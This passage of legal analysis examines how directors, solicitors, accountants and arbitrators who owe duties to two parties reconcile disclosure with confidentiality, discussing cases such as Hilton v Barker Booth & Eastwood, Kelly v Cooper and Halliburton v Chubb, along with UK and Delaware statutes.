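Shell's difficulty depended partly on whether the law treated it as knowing what its nominees knew. The traditional English rule comes from *Re Hampshire Land* (1896). A land company borrowed from a building society without properly telling its own shareholders what they were voting on. The same man was secretary of both organisations and knew the shareholders had not been properly informed. When the land company failed, its liquidator argued that the society had known too, through its secretary, and so could not claim repayment.

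Vaughan Williams J rejected the argument. He held that when someone is an officer of two companies, what they learn at one counts as the knowledge of the other only if they had a duty to pass it on to the other company and a duty to receive it on that company's behalf. The secretary had no duty to tell the building society about irregularities at the land company, so the society could claim its money.

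*Hampshire Land* therefore leaves open when a director must reveal another company's secrets. A court must decide that first, because whether it imputes her knowledge to the company depends on the answer. If *Harkness* is right that a nominee must keep board discussions from her nominator, courts will not usually impute her knowledge to the nominator under this rule. American courts reach much the same result through their exception for knowledge an agent holds in confidence.

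Austin is less sure that confidentiality always blocks imputation. He concludes that the securities chapter of Australia's Corporations Law, which included the insider trading rules, probably treated a corporate nominator as knowing what its nominee knew, even if she could not lawfully tell the nominator. This applied if she was its agent and acted within her authority. He thought the general law might not be very different. A nominator could then face legal consequences for facts it had never heard. He advises nominators to insist on a free flow of information or make sure that the director is not their agent.

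### Is silence itself a breach?

In *Weinberger* and *Haley*, the directors kept quiet while their colleagues were deciding on a transaction. It is less clear whether a director breaches a duty merely by failing to tell the company something it would want to know. The English Court of Appeal found such a breach in *Item Software v Fassihi* (2004).

Fassihi's company was trying to renew an important contract. He encouraged its managing director to bargain hard while secretly trying to take the business for himself, which he failed to do. The trial judge found that Fassihi's encouragement had not caused the managing director's tough stance, but that the managing director would have been so shocked to learn of the plot that he would have accepted the other side's terms. The company had therefore lost the contract because Fassihi had not disclosed his plot.

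Ho and Lee's *A Director's Duty to Confess* explains why holding the director liable departed from earlier law. The House of Lords had ruled in *Bell v Lever Brothers* (1932) that employees need not confess their own wrongdoing. Directors who took an opportunity for themselves had to hand over the profit unless the company had given informed consent. Disclosure was a way for those directors to avoid liability, but failing to disclose was not in itself a wrong.

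In *Fassihi*, Arden LJ relied on every director's basic duty to act in what he honestly considers the company's best interests, and did not create a separate duty to confess. Fassihi could not reasonably have thought his company was better off not knowing that he was plotting against it. As Ho and Lee read the judgment, a director must speak when he believes the company's interests require it, and a court may infer that belief from the facts. They prefer to base the result on a narrower duty not to act intending to harm the company.

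In *P & V Industries v Porto* (2006), a judge in Victoria, Australia, rejected *Fassihi*. She held that under Australian law a fiduciary, someone legally required to put another's interests first, has only the fiduciary duties to avoid conflicts and not to make unauthorised profits. Both are prohibitions, so neither requires the fiduciary to volunteer information.

Nosworthy (2016), in *A Director's Fiduciary Duty of Disclosure*, defends the Australian position that fiduciary duties only prohibit conduct. She argues against *Fraser v NRMA Holdings* (1995), in which an Australian appeal court said that directors owe a fiduciary duty to inform shareholders fully before a vote. Of the six older cases the court cited, Nosworthy finds that five never describe the duty as fiduciary, and that the sixth, from Ontario, confuses fiduciary duties with the wider set of duties that arise in equity. A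 year after *Fraser*, the High Court of Australia emphasised in *Breen v Williams* that fiduciary duties are only prohibitions. Nosworthy concludes that disclosure in this area is usually a defence, because a director who obtains informed consent has not broken the rules on conflicts and profits.

Nosworthy objects to calling directors' duty to disclose conflicts "fiduciary". She does not argue that directors may keep their conflicts secret, and Australian statutes already require them to disclose many of their interests. The label matters because it affects the remedies and who can be sued. Outsiders who knowingly help a director commit a fiduciary breach may also be liable, as the banks that had dealt with the directors of the collapsed Bell Group risked being. The lower courts in the Bell litigation were willing to treat some positive duties as fiduciary, but the parties settled before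 the High Court could rule.

Her historical argument is strong against *Fraser* but weaker against *Fassihi*. Arden LJ did not need old cases that described disclosure as fiduciary, because she applied a broad duty of good faith to new facts. The weakness of Arden LJ's approach is that it leaves the scope of the duty unclear. If directors must report whatever the company would benefit from knowing, the duty might seem to cover a second company's secrets too.

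The duty to disclose in Fassihi probably does not extend to another company's confidential information, since Fassihi had only his own secret to protect. A director who reveals another company's confidential information may expose her own board to a claim, because a recipient who knows that the information came from a breach of confidence can also become bound to keep it secret. She could honestly conclude that her company is better off without it. She would have a much weaker case for hiding her conflict of duties.

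English courts have required directors to report some outsiders' plans. Ho and Lee describe *British Midland Tool* (2003), in which a former director had started competing with the company and was trying to recruit its staff. Three directors still in office knew this and said nothing, and the judge held that they should have reported it. Directors do not owe a rival a duty of confidentiality merely because they went along with its wish to keep an attempt to poach staff quiet. The case is harder when a director learns of a competitor's lawful plans through a legitimate second job.

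### The UK Companies Act 2006

The Companies Act put the main duties of British directors into statute. Section 172 restates the duty of good faith on which Arden LJ had relied. Section 175 requires a director to avoid situations in which she has, or could have, an interest that conflicts with the company's. The section expressly covers conflicts of duties, so a director who sits on the boards of two competing companies can breach it even if she has nothing to gain.

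The other directors can authorise such a situation in advance. In a private company they may do so unless the articles of association (the company's internal rules) prevent it, while in a public company the articles must permit it. The director concerned does not count towards the quorum, and the authorisation is valid only if it would have passed without her vote.

Under section 177, a director who has a direct or indirect interest in a proposed transaction with the company must declare the "nature and extent" of that interest to the other directors before the company enters into the transaction. She must make a further declaration if the first proves incomplete. She need not tell them what they already know, or declare an interest that nobody could reasonably regard as likely to cause a conflict. Section 182 imposes a similar duty for existing transactions, and breaching it is a crime.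 The requirement to state the extent of an interest would probably have covered a pay proposal like Haley's, even though his board knew that he had some interest in the merger.

The Act comes close to requiring the third level of disclosure from a director who sits on two boards. She can give a general notice that she is an officer of a named company, and her colleagues will then treat her as interested in any later transaction with it. These sections do not require her to reveal that company's secrets. Many companies' articles go further and give up the company's claim to such secrets in advance. They expressly provide that a director with an authorised outside position need not disclose confidential information she obtains there, and may stay away from meetings where it would be relevant.

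Board authorisation works less well when even the second company's name is secret. If a director joins the board of a company that is secretly preparing a takeover bid, her colleagues on the first board cannot authorise a conflict they don't know about, and she cannot describe it without exposing the bid. Unless the bidder consents to disclosure, she should not hold both positions.

### Delaware's 2025 amendment

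Delaware moved towards giving directors more certainty on March 25, 2025, when it amended section 144 of its General Corporation Law, which covers transactions in which directors, officers or controlling shareholders have an interest. The old section dealt with whether such a transaction was void. Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains that the new one also protects the interested person from damages and court orders if the company follows the required steps. One route for a director or officer is to disclose the interest to the board and get approval from a majority of the disinterested directors. Another is to disclose it to the shareholders and get their approval.

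If the company takes neither route, the interested person must prove that the transaction is fair to the company and its shareholders. Mondaq's *Delaware Amends DGCL Section 144 to Add Safe Harbors* notes that Delaware courts have called this their most onerous standard. When a controlling shareholder buys out everyone else, as Signal did, section 144 requires either proof of fairness or approval from both a committee of disinterested directors and the other shareholders.

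Shareholders challenged the amendment in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it on February 27, 2026, including its application to some earlier transactions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). The case was about the legislature's powers, so the court did not have to decide how much a director must disclose to qualify for protection. Haynes Boone had warned in *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform* that it was unclear how far the amendments overrule earlier decisions.

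Delaware now has the safe harbor that the Weinberger court said did not exist, but Signal's directors would not have qualified for it. UOP's outside directors and shareholders approved the deal without seeing the study, and uninformed approval protects no one. Haley would have the same problem if the allegations against him were true. The amendment gives conflicted directors more reason to disclose, because a full account now brings much stronger protection from suit.

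Under the amended section, nomination by an interested party does not by itself show that a director is biased. The law also presumes that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board has found her independent under stock exchange rules, unless she is a party to the transaction. A plaintiff who suspects a nominee of divided loyalty will therefore need specific facts about her ties, and the nominee may be the only person who knows them.

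Section 144 is less helpful to a director who knows a relevant secret of the other side. It requires the board to know the material facts about the transaction as well as about her interest, and it has no exception for facts she must keep confidential. She can tell her colleagues that she also serves the buyer, but she cannot tell them the highest price the buyer would pay. If a court regarded that price as material, as the court did in Weinberger, disclosing her role with the buyer might not be enough to gain the section's protection. Her safest course is still to take no part on either side and leave the bargaining to directors who do not know the price.

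## Solicitors and accountants with two clients

A director who stays out of a decision can leave it to the other directors. Solicitors and accountants who hold one client's secret have no such colleagues to advise another client, who may be relying on them alone. English courts have held some advisers liable for keeping such a secret and excused others, depending largely on what the uninformed client could expect when hiring them. In the early 1980s, one American accounting firm lost in court for staying silent about a client, and another lost for warning people about a client.

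### Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood

In 1990 Neil Bromage proposed a deal to Ian Hilton, a property developer. Hilton would buy a site near Preston in northern England, build six flats on it and sell them to Bromage. Bromage had recently finished a prison sentence for fraudulent trading and for obtaining credit and helping to manage a company while bankrupt. Hilton did not know this, but the solicitors Barker Booth & Eastwood did because they had defended Bromage.

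Kevin Gorman, the partner who had handled the defence, met the two men three times that summer. The Court of Appeal's *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood (A Firm)* (2002) recounts that at the last meeting he told Hilton he could not act for both men, and suggested that Hilton use Barry Scott, a junior employee of the same firm, instead. Hilton then agreed to buy the land for £85,000 and to sell the finished flats for £351,000. When the flats were ready, Bromage could not pay. Hilton's bank sold them in 1994 for £180,000, much less than he had spent, and his business collapsed.

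Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that the firm had broken the professional rule against acting for both buyer and seller, and that telling Hilton about the convictions would have breached the firm's duty to Bromage. The convictions were on the public record, so they were not strictly secret, but a solicitor who volunteers damaging facts about a client is working against that client.

The trial judge accepted that Hilton would never have signed if he had known of Bromage's past, but awarded him nothing. In his view, the firm's only breach of duty to Hilton was continuing to act for him. If it had stopped, Hilton would have gone to another solicitor, who would not have known about the convictions either, and he would have lost the same money.

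Hilton lost again on appeal. According to the Estates Gazette's *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood*, the appeal judges read an unwritten term into his contract with the firm, under which its duty to inform him did not cover anything it was legally obliged to keep confidential. This makes some sense, because few people hire a solicitor expecting to hear other clients' secrets, and an honest solicitor could not promise to reveal them.

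The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, reversed the decision in February 2005. English courts add a term to a contract only if both parties would obviously have agreed to it or the contract could not work without it. This term met neither test. Hilton would have had to agree that the firm owed him less information because it had failed to send him to an independent solicitor. Lord Walker, quoted in the Law Gazette, said that letting the first breach excuse a second, more serious one "seems contrary to common sense and justice".

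The Lords held that a solicitor who takes on irreconcilable duties owes both in full, with neither taking priority, and may have to perform one and pay compensation for failing to perform the other. They followed *Moody v Cox* (1917), in which a solicitor sold trust property to his own client without disclosing valuations suggesting that the client was paying too much. He argued that he owed silence to the trust's beneficiaries, but the judges said that he had only himself to blame. Lord Cozens-Hardy said that the solicitor should have warned the client beforehand and obtained his agreement to less than full disclosure or, better, refused the business.

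American agency law would probably lead to a similar result, because § 8.06(2) of the Restatement does not excuse an agent who acts for both sides of a deal and keeps one side's confidences.

The trial judge's point about causation remains a difficulty, because the ruling gave Hilton a claim for a loss that he might well have suffered even if the firm had obeyed the rules. The Lords said that simply refusing to act would not have been enough, and that the firm should have told him to start afresh with new solicitors and not to rely on any advice it had already given. That might have made him wary, but it would not have revealed the convictions.

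The better argument for the ruling is its effect on solicitors' incentives. Hilton's solicitor, Neil Jones, told the Law Gazette that under the earlier decision a solicitor was better off acting for both clients, because the duty to one reduced the duty to the other. The firm's solicitor, Iain Fraser, worried that firms that discover a conflict only after taking on both clients could remain liable for what they had failed to say in the meantime, even after sending one client elsewhere. His concern is fair, but Gorman knew about the convictions from the start. The Lords stressed that the firm had chosen its position, so their reasoning applies less well to a firm that could not have foreseen the conflict.

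Lord Walker said that the firm had lent Bromage his deposit to "clothe him with the appearance of being a man of substance". Getzler (2006) suggests in *Fiduciary Duty* that the Lords may have been stricter because of this hidden self-dealing and the firm's active preference for the buyer, but the rule they stated does not depend on either.

### Kelly v Cooper

Horace Kelly owned Caliban, a seafront house in Bermuda, and hired the estate agents Cooper Associates to sell it. The same agents were selling the house next door, Vertigo, for a Mr Brant. In April 1985 they showed both to the American businessman Ross Perot. Perot offered $2 million for Vertigo, and on the day Brant accepted, Perot offered $2.5 million for Caliban. Kelly accepted without knowing about the other purchase. When he found out, he refused to pay the agents' commission of $125,000 and sued them for keeping the information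 from him.

In *Kelly v. Cooper* (1993), the trial judge awarded Kelly $200,000. He thought that an agent who chose to act for two principals could not be forced to reveal one's secrets to the other, but could have to pay damages for withholding them. The Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from Bermuda, decided that the agents had done nothing wrong. The Lords later took much the same view as the trial judge when they considered the solicitors in *Hilton*.

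The judges agreed that the secret mattered, since a buyer who wants two adjoining houses may pay extra to get both. But an agent's duties depend on the contract. Estate agents could not do business if each could serve only one seller, and they inevitably learn confidential information from competing sellers. Kelly was "well aware" of this when he hired the firm. His contract therefore contained an unwritten term allowing the agents to act for other sellers and keep those sellers' secrets, and it could not also have required them to tell him about Perot's offer for Vertigo. For the same reason, the judges accepted the agents' financial interest in selling Vertigo.

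The Privy Council distinguished an earlier English case, *North and South Trust v Berkeley*. In that case, insurance brokers had arranged a policy for a client, who later made a claim. The brokers then agreed to obtain an assessor's report for the insurers and refused to show it to their client. They were liable because nothing in their original relationship with the client suggested that they could work for the opposing side.

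Two parts of *Kelly* are less convincing as a guide to what advisers should do. The first is a conversation on April 23 in which Kelly asked one of the agents whether Perot would raise his offer. She said she felt he would not, though Kelly was free to make a counter-offer. She may have believed this, but she did more than stay silent. A client who knows that his agent keeps other sellers' secrets has not obviously agreed to let her give an opinion while withholding the most relevant fact. The judgment recounts the exchange without treating it as a separate wrong.

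The judges also left open whether the agents should have sought consent, because Kelly had represented himself at trial and had not made this argument. Once the agents knew that Perot wanted both houses, the only possible solution was for both owners to agree to share the information. The owners might well have agreed, since an expert witness thought the information was significant to both of them. But a specific request to Brant would have revealed Perot's interest in Caliban. The agents could have avoided this by asking each owner for general permission at the start.

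Getzler thinks the Privy Council was too quick to find that Kelly had given up his right to the information, and he reads *Hilton* as narrowing the decision. His criticism has some force, because a client who knows how a trade works may never have thought about what he is giving up. But the opposite rule would have put the agents in an impossible position, because every offer on one house could be useful to the owner of another.

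### What the client could expect

The secret was material in both *Hilton* and *Kelly*, so its importance does not explain the difference between them. Nor can the difference be explained by the client's knowledge alone that the adviser had another client. Hilton had visited Gorman with Bromage and had heard Gorman say that he could not act for both men. In *Moody*, too, the court was willing to assume that the buyer knew his solicitor owed duties to the trust. But Warrington LJ pointed out that the buyer did not know there were facts that would lower the price, and had no reason to expect that his solicitor would fail in his duty to him.

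A client must therefore know about the adviser's other relationship and also have reason to expect less information. Anyone selling a house through a busy estate agent has reason to expect less, but someone whose solicitor is handling a sale can expect to hear anything relevant the solicitor knows, unless the solicitor has clearly said otherwise. Similarly, the third level of disclosure, naming the other client, may be enough for a governing body to manage a conflict but not enough to excuse the adviser's silence.

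### Harlequin v Wilkins Kennedy

An English judge had to decide in 2016 which of these models fits accountants. Harlequin was building a resort in St Vincent, in the Caribbean, with deposits that buyers had paid on holiday homes. It paid its contractor, ICE, about $52 million without a written contract. The firm Wilkins Kennedy, mainly through its partner Martin MacDonald, acted as Harlequin's accountants and business advisers from 2006 to 2010.

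In autumn 2009 another office of Wilkins Kennedy agreed to act for ICE. Jeremy Newman, who had been giving Harlequin tax advice, became ICE's chief financial officer, which gave him an incentive to get as much money as possible from his own client. Coulson (2016), in *Harlequin and Ors v Wilkins Kennedy (No. 3)*, found that the firm had been "completely blind to the clear and obvious conflict of interest". The firm's internal documents from early 2010 showed that it was trying to protect ICE no matter what and to keep Harlequin paying. Harlequin argued that the firm should have refused to act for ICE and told Harlequin that ICE was misusing its money, even though that information was confidential to ICE.

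Harlequin lost on the second point. Paul Webb, a solicitor, writes in the legal directory Chambers that the judge, Coulson, compared *Kelly* with *Hilton* and placed accountants nearer to estate agents. A solicitor, Coulson said, "acts in a different professional, regulatory and ethical context to an accountant." He also refused to treat the firm as a fiduciary, calling its work a straightforward agreement for professional services. But he found the firm negligent for failing to advise Harlequin to get a proper contract with ICE. Ellis reports in *Harlequin wins $11.6m in case against ex-accountants* that damages exceeded $11.6 million and that the judge proposed to hold the money in escrow while Harlequin and its investors settled who should have it.

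The comparison with estate agents fits many accountants, because a company that hires a large firm to prepare its tax return knows that the firm has hundreds of other clients, possibly including its competitors. It fits MacDonald less well, because Coulson himself found that he was in effect Harlequin's finance director. Harlequin had been relying on him for about three years when his firm took on ICE, the contractor. When it hired him, Harlequin had no reason to expect that his firm would advise the other side of the same project. His position was closer to that of the insurance brokers in *North and South Trust* than to that of an estate agent with two houses to sell. If the firm should never have accepted ICE as a client, excusing its silence because ICE was a client would let one breach excuse another, which the Lords refused to do in *Hilton*.

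Wilkins Kennedy could have addressed its conflict of interest in writing. In its terms for another Harlequin company, the firm said it would not use one client's confidential information to benefit another, and promised to discuss safeguards if it found a conflict. Coulson held that these terms did not apply to the company building the resort. MacDonald agreed in evidence that clients had to be told about conflicts, but the firm did not set this one out in writing when it began acting for ICE. Similarly, when a lab hires an external evaluator that already tests other labs' models, their contract can specify what the evaluator will not tell the lab.

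### Fund of Funds v. Arthur Andersen

Auditors differ from other accountants because they give an opinion on whether a client's accounts are sound. Arthur Andersen, then one of the eight largest accounting firms, audited both a mutual fund called Fund of Funds and the companies of John King, a Denver oil and mineral developer who began selling properties to the fund in 1968. King had told the fund's directors that he would charge the fund prices no less favourable than those he charged his 200 or so other customers.

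King charged the fund far more than he charged other buyers. *Fund of Funds, Ltd. v. Arthur Andersen & Co* (Stewart, 1982) gives figures from Andersen's own working papers. In 1968, King's main company made a profit of 62% of the sale price on sales to the fund, compared with 16.8% and 37.8% on sales to two of King's affiliates. By September 1969, its profit on sales to the fund had reached 68.2%, while the highest figure among its other customers that had bought more than $1 million of property was 24.4%.

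Andersen's Denver office audited King's companies and did much of the work on the fund's natural resources account. The same partner and manager ran both jobs, and the office used King's records to audit the fund's purchases. The Denver staff had not seen the minutes recording King's promise about prices, but Andersen's Swiss office had a copy. The firm as a whole therefore had a record of the promise and the evidence that King was breaking it, even if nobody had connected the two.

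Andersen also knew about a suspicious sale. In late 1968 King arranged for a Seattle brokerage to buy a tenth of one of the fund's holdings, so that the fund could value the rest at the same rate. King had lent the brokerage the $88,000 down payment. An Andersen partner learned of the loan in January 1969, before the firm issued its audit report on the fund. The auditors already doubted the valuation and had decided to write to the fund's directors about it, but they never sent the letter. They let the gain stand on the ground that it was too small to matter.

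The fund sued after King arranged a larger sale of Arctic exploration rights, again by secretly promising to finance a buyer. That sale had been used to value the fund's remaining Arctic interest at $119 million. After 55 days of trial, a jury held Andersen liable for fraud, breach of contract and violations of federal securities law. It set damages at about $48 million for the overcharging and $32.8 million for the inflated valuations, before the court deducted earlier settlements and added interest.

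Andersen's contract made silence especially hard to defend. In its engagement letters, Andersen warned that an audit was not designed to find wrongdoing, but promised that "any irregularities coming to our attention would be reported to you immediately." The letters made no exception for what it learned from other clients. Andersen had thus promised to give the fund information that it might have to get from King in confidence, and it kept auditing both.

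Andersen could have protected the fund without handing over King's cost records by pressing King to disclose his profits, refusing to approve the fund's accounts, or giving up one of the audits as soon as it saw the problem. Resigning would have ended the reassurance the fund took from Andersen's clean audit reports, though it would not have fulfilled Andersen's promise to report irregularities.

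### Wagenheim v. Alexander Grant

Alexander Grant, another large accounting firm, did speak up about a client, Consolidata Services. Consolidata, an Ohio company founded by Joel Wagenheim, handled payrolls for small and medium-sized businesses. Its customers sent it money to pay their staff, along with deposits that it was free to use. Many of these customers were also Grant's clients.

In January 1978 Grant's accountants met Consolidata's president, Tom Ryan, to discuss an overdue bill. He gave them a financial statement, from which they worked out that the payroll accounts were $150,000 short. On the advice of Grant's in-house lawyer, they asked him to warn his customers before taking any more of their money, but he refused. At a second meeting, on February 6, Wagenheim asked for time to raise the missing money. Ryan resigned soon afterwards.

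The next day Grant began phoning the clients it shared with Consolidata and advising them not to send any more payroll money. Most of them cancelled their contracts, and Consolidata closed ten days after the calls. There was no evidence that it had ever missed a payroll before then.

A jury awarded Consolidata $350,000 and its founder, Wagenheim, $970,000, including $750,000 in punitive damages. On appeal, Strausbaugh (1983), in *Wagenheim v. Alexander Grant & Co*, upheld Grant's liability to Consolidata but ordered a new trial on the amount, because the company had not proved what its business was worth. He overturned the founder's award because Grant had learned the secret from Consolidata and owed the duty of confidentiality to the company, not to Wagenheim.

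The case appeared to be the first of its kind in the United States. Strausbaugh found a duty of confidentiality implied in every contract between an accountant and a client, supported by Ohio's professional code. The duty could yield to an overriding public interest, but insolvency alone did not justify the calls. Grant should first have investigated whether Consolidata was defrauding its customers and whether those customers were in immediate danger of serious loss. The evidence allowed the jury to find that Consolidata could have recovered.

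Grant argued that it had not told anyone about Consolidata's finances. The court thought its warning was as harmful as full disclosure, or "perhaps even worse", because clients trusted their accountants but had no facts with which to judge the advice. This is a serious objection to vague warnings, but not to every limited disclosure. Grant told its clients what to do, and the advice made sense only if Consolidata was in trouble. If a client had asked about Consolidata, Grant could have replied that it also worked for the company and could not advise on it. The client would then have known to seek advice elsewhere, and Grant would not have passed judgment on Consolidata.

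### Reconciling the two accounting cases

The two firms had made different promises. Andersen had agreed to report irregularities to the fund and was approving the fund's accounts, so its silence made its own reports misleading. Nothing in Strausbaugh's account suggests that Grant had promised its other clients to watch over Consolidata, or had approved any accounts that concealed the missing money. Andersen also had several years of King's prices and knew who had financed the brokerage's down payment, while Grant had one financial statement and about two weeks to think about it.

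This explains the results better than it helps an accountant who has just found a shortfall. If Grant had waited and Consolidata had collapsed with its customers' payroll money, those customers might have sued Grant for not warning them. The court's requirement to investigate reduces the risk of a false alarm, but investigating takes time and the client may not cooperate. It is safer to deal with the conflict before accepting the second client, when the firm can still limit what it promises or turn the work down.

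### Model Rule 1.7

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind lawyers in states that have adopted them. Under Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict if one client's interests are directly adverse to another's, or if there is a significant risk that her duties to someone else will materially limit what she can do for a client.

She may still act if four conditions hold. She must reasonably believe that she can represent each affected client competently and diligently, and the law must not forbid the representation. The clients must not be asserting claims against each other in the same proceeding before a court or tribunal. Each client must give informed consent, confirmed in writing.

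Confidentiality can make the last condition impossible to meet. Under Comment 19, if a lawyer acts for different clients in related matters and one refuses to allow the disclosure that the other needs to make an informed decision, the lawyer "cannot properly ask the latter to consent." Gorman would have needed Bromage's permission to tell Hilton about the convictions. Without it, Hilton's signature on a form acknowledging that the firm also acted for Bromage would not have cured the conflict.

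The comments do allow some agreements about secrets in advance. Clients who hire one lawyer jointly may sometimes agree, after a proper explanation, that the lawyer will keep certain information from one of them. A client may also consent to future conflicts if it reasonably understands the risks, which is more likely if it often uses lawyers and has independent advice on the consent. These agreements resemble the one the Privy Council inferred in *Kelly*, except that the client has actually considered the question. They work best for secrets the lawyer does not yet know. Once she holds a fact that would decide whether the client hires her, a general agreement not to be told other people's secrets looks much less like informed consent.

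A lawyer who cannot obtain valid consent must decline the work or, if the conflict arises later, usually withdraw. Arbitrators can face a similar duty. When a lawyer needs a court's permission to withdraw, the comments to Rule 1.16 provide that the court should ordinarily accept the explanation that "professional considerations" require it. This explanation reveals little more than the first level of disclosure, and it works partly because judges hear it often enough not to assume the worst about the client.

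## Arbitrators with overlapping cases

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties to a dispute choose and pay. She must tell them anything that could cast doubt on her impartiality, and she must keep each case secret from outsiders. Specialist arbitrators often have several cases at once. If two of an arbitrator's cases overlap, the parties in one may have good reason to hear about the other, which she is supposed to keep private.

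When a solicitor has two irreconcilable duties, English courts enforce both and hold the solicitor liable for whichever one they breach. For arbitrators, the courts have established what to do before the duties conflict. The main authority is *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), in which the UK Supreme Court ruled directly on how a duty to disclose fits with a duty of confidentiality.

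### Three cases about one oil rig

In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven people. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had done cementing work on the well. Both companies paid large settlements, about $1.1 billion in Halliburton's case, and then claimed on their liability insurance with Chubb. Chubb refused both claims on similar grounds, arguing that the settlements were unreasonable. The policies used a standard contract called the Bermuda Form, which required disputes to go to private arbitration.

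Halliburton and Chubb each chose one arbitrator for Halliburton's claim, but the two arbitrators could not agree on a chairman. In June 2015 the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, an experienced English arbitrator whom Chubb had proposed and Halliburton had opposed. Before his appointment, Rokison disclosed that Chubb had appointed him in earlier arbitrations and that he was sitting in two current ones involving Chubb.

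That December, Chubb appointed Rokison to the tribunal for Transocean's claim as well. He told Transocean about the Halliburton case but did not tell Halliburton about this appointment. In August 2016 he joined a third tribunal, for a claim by Transocean against a different insurer, and again nobody told Halliburton.

Halliburton found out about the overlapping cases in November 2016. Chubb was a party to two of them, so it could watch how Rokison reacted to evidence and arguments in one and adjust what it said in the other. Halliburton could not do this and had not known that Chubb could. *Resignation in the Face of Confidentiality?* (Dias, 2019) describes a building dispute, *Beumer v Vinci*, in which this kind of ignorance did real harm. The same adjudicator heard two disputes in which Beumer argued opposite positions. Vinci, Beumer's opponent in the second, did not know about the first,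 and the judge held that the adjudicator should have disclosed it.

Rokison replied that it had not occurred to him that he needed to tell Halliburton. He apologised and offered to consider leaving the Transocean cases if a preliminary point did not end them. Halliburton wanted him to leave its own case instead, but Chubb objected to the delay and expense. Rokison wrote that he would resign if he had only his own interests to consider, but that he owed it to both parties to stay on if one of them insisted. He invited them to agree on a replacement. Halliburton asked the High Court to remove him.

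The High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court all refused to remove the chairman. The tribunal had decided the insurance claim in Chubb's favour long before the last ruling. William Park, the arbitrator Halliburton chose, recorded his "profound disquiet about the arbitration's fairness". But Halliburton had appointed Park in three Deepwater Horizon cases against different insurers without formally disclosing it. Its lawyers said that their proposal to merge the cases had made this clear. The Supreme Court held that an arbitrator chosen by one side has the same duty to disclose as a chairman.

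### When an arbitrator must disclose

The High Court judge had thought Rokison had nothing to disclose, because sitting in overlapping cases did not make him look biased. Lord Hodge, who wrote the Supreme Court's main judgment, disagreed and held in paragraphs 76 to 81 that disclosure is a legal duty, not just good practice. The Arbitration Act 1996 requires arbitrators to act fairly and impartially. An arbitrator who hides a connection is not treating a party fairly, because the party cannot object to something it doesn't know about. Lord Hodge gave the example of an arbitrator with close financial ties to one side.

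The duty to disclose is more important because arbitration is private. A company can send a lawyer to sit in on a court case that may affect it, but it can't do the same with an arbitration between other parties.

Paragraphs 107 to 116 set out an objective test for what an arbitrator must disclose. The court imagines a fair-minded observer who knows the facts and the customs of the trade and is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious. The arbitrator must disclose anything that might reasonably lead this observer to see a real possibility of bias.

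An arbitrator need not disclose trivial matters, because doing so would worry the parties needlessly and encourage vexatious challenges. If the observer would definitely see a real possibility of bias, disclosure usually will not cure the problem and the arbitrator should not take the case. The duty to disclose matters most between these extremes, where a fact may look bad until she explains it.

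By this test, Rokison should have told Halliburton in December 2015 about the Transocean case. Nobody knew then that a preliminary point would decide that case, and two possibly overlapping cases with only one party in common could reasonably have raised doubts about his impartiality.

### Consent instead of an exception to secrecy

The Court of Appeal had treated the duty to disclose as an exception to confidentiality. Dias objected that this was unfair to a company in Transocean's position, which had bargained for privacy and would lose it because of a dispute between other parties.

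The Supreme Court did not adopt the exception. Under paragraph 88, an arbitrator may disclose confidential information about a case only if the parties to that case consent. She therefore needs consent from the parties in her existing case to tell the new parties about it, and consent from the new parties to tell the existing parties about the new case. If she cannot get consent for a disclosure she needs to make, she must decline the later appointment.

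Neither duty is therefore "superior" in the sense of § 8.11 of the Restatement. The arbitrator must respect both, and if she can't, she must give up the new work. This is reasonable because she is free to refuse that work. In a separate judgment, Lady Arden stressed that the need to disclose arises only because the arbitrator wants another appointment.

The rule would be burdensome if every disclosure needed a signature, but a court can also infer consent from the arbitration agreement and the customs of the trade. Paragraphs 89 to 92 explain how this works in different kinds of arbitration:

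- Some arbitration institutions, such as the International Chamber of Commerce, have rules that require arbitrators to disclose possible conflicts. Parties who adopt these rules accept that an arbitrator may have to mention their case to the parties in another one.
- In shipping and commodity disputes, a small group of arbitrators often hears several cases about the same event. Everyone in the trade knows and accepts this, so arbitrators need not disclose it and the question of consent does not arise.
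- In arbitrations outside any institution, the parties may have agreed to hide even the existence of their case. The arbitrator then needs express consent from both sides to mention it.

Bermuda Form cases are run outside arbitration institutions, but the parties here had not agreed to total secrecy. After the hearing, the judges asked both sides and five arbitration bodies for more information about normal practice. The replies showed that arbitrators in England commonly disclosed related cases in general terms without asking anyone's permission.

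In paragraphs 100 to 104, Lord Hodge approved this practice. An arbitrator may reveal that a related case exists and name the party common to both cases, but she may not name the other party without its consent. The common party consents by seeking to appoint her. Lord Hodge's reasoning about the other party is less clear, because he held both that its consent to this limited disclosure was unnecessary and that the parties owed secrecy had implicitly agreed to it.

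Lady Arden's explanation was simpler. She thought a general description usually does not breach the other party's confidentiality at all, because it does not identify that party. So the arbitrator needs the other party's consent if listeners could work out who that party is.

That qualification could have mattered here, although nobody argued the point. If Rokison had told Halliburton that Chubb was defending another claim over the Deepwater Horizon, Halliburton might well have guessed that Transocean was making it, because an American court had divided the blame for the disaster among only three companies, including Halliburton. The Supreme Court still held that Rokison could have made this disclosure without asking Transocean, so in practice it tolerated some risk that the listener would guess who the other party was.

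### Rokison's disclosure to Transocean

Rokison had already shown how to make a limited disclosure. Before he joined the Transocean tribunal, he wrote a short statement, which Chubb's solicitors passed on. He said he had three pending cases involving Chubb and explained how he had been appointed in each. He added that one concerned "a different aspect of the Deepwater Horizon incident". He did not think any of this affected his impartiality, but he believed it "ought to be disclosed at this stage, rather than risking possible disruption" later.

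In the statement, the arbitrator disclosed that he had a private case, what kind of matter it concerned, and that one of the two parties to whom he owed secrecy was Chubb, which Transocean already knew. He did not name Halliburton or describe the issues in its case. Transocean did not object to his appointment.

According to paragraph 146, Rokison should have named Chubb to Halliburton, said whether Chubb was appointing him directly or proposing him to someone else, and explained that the new case arose from the same incident. He could also have said in general terms whether similar issues were likely to come up. He would have needed express consent from both Chubb and Transocean to disclose anything more.

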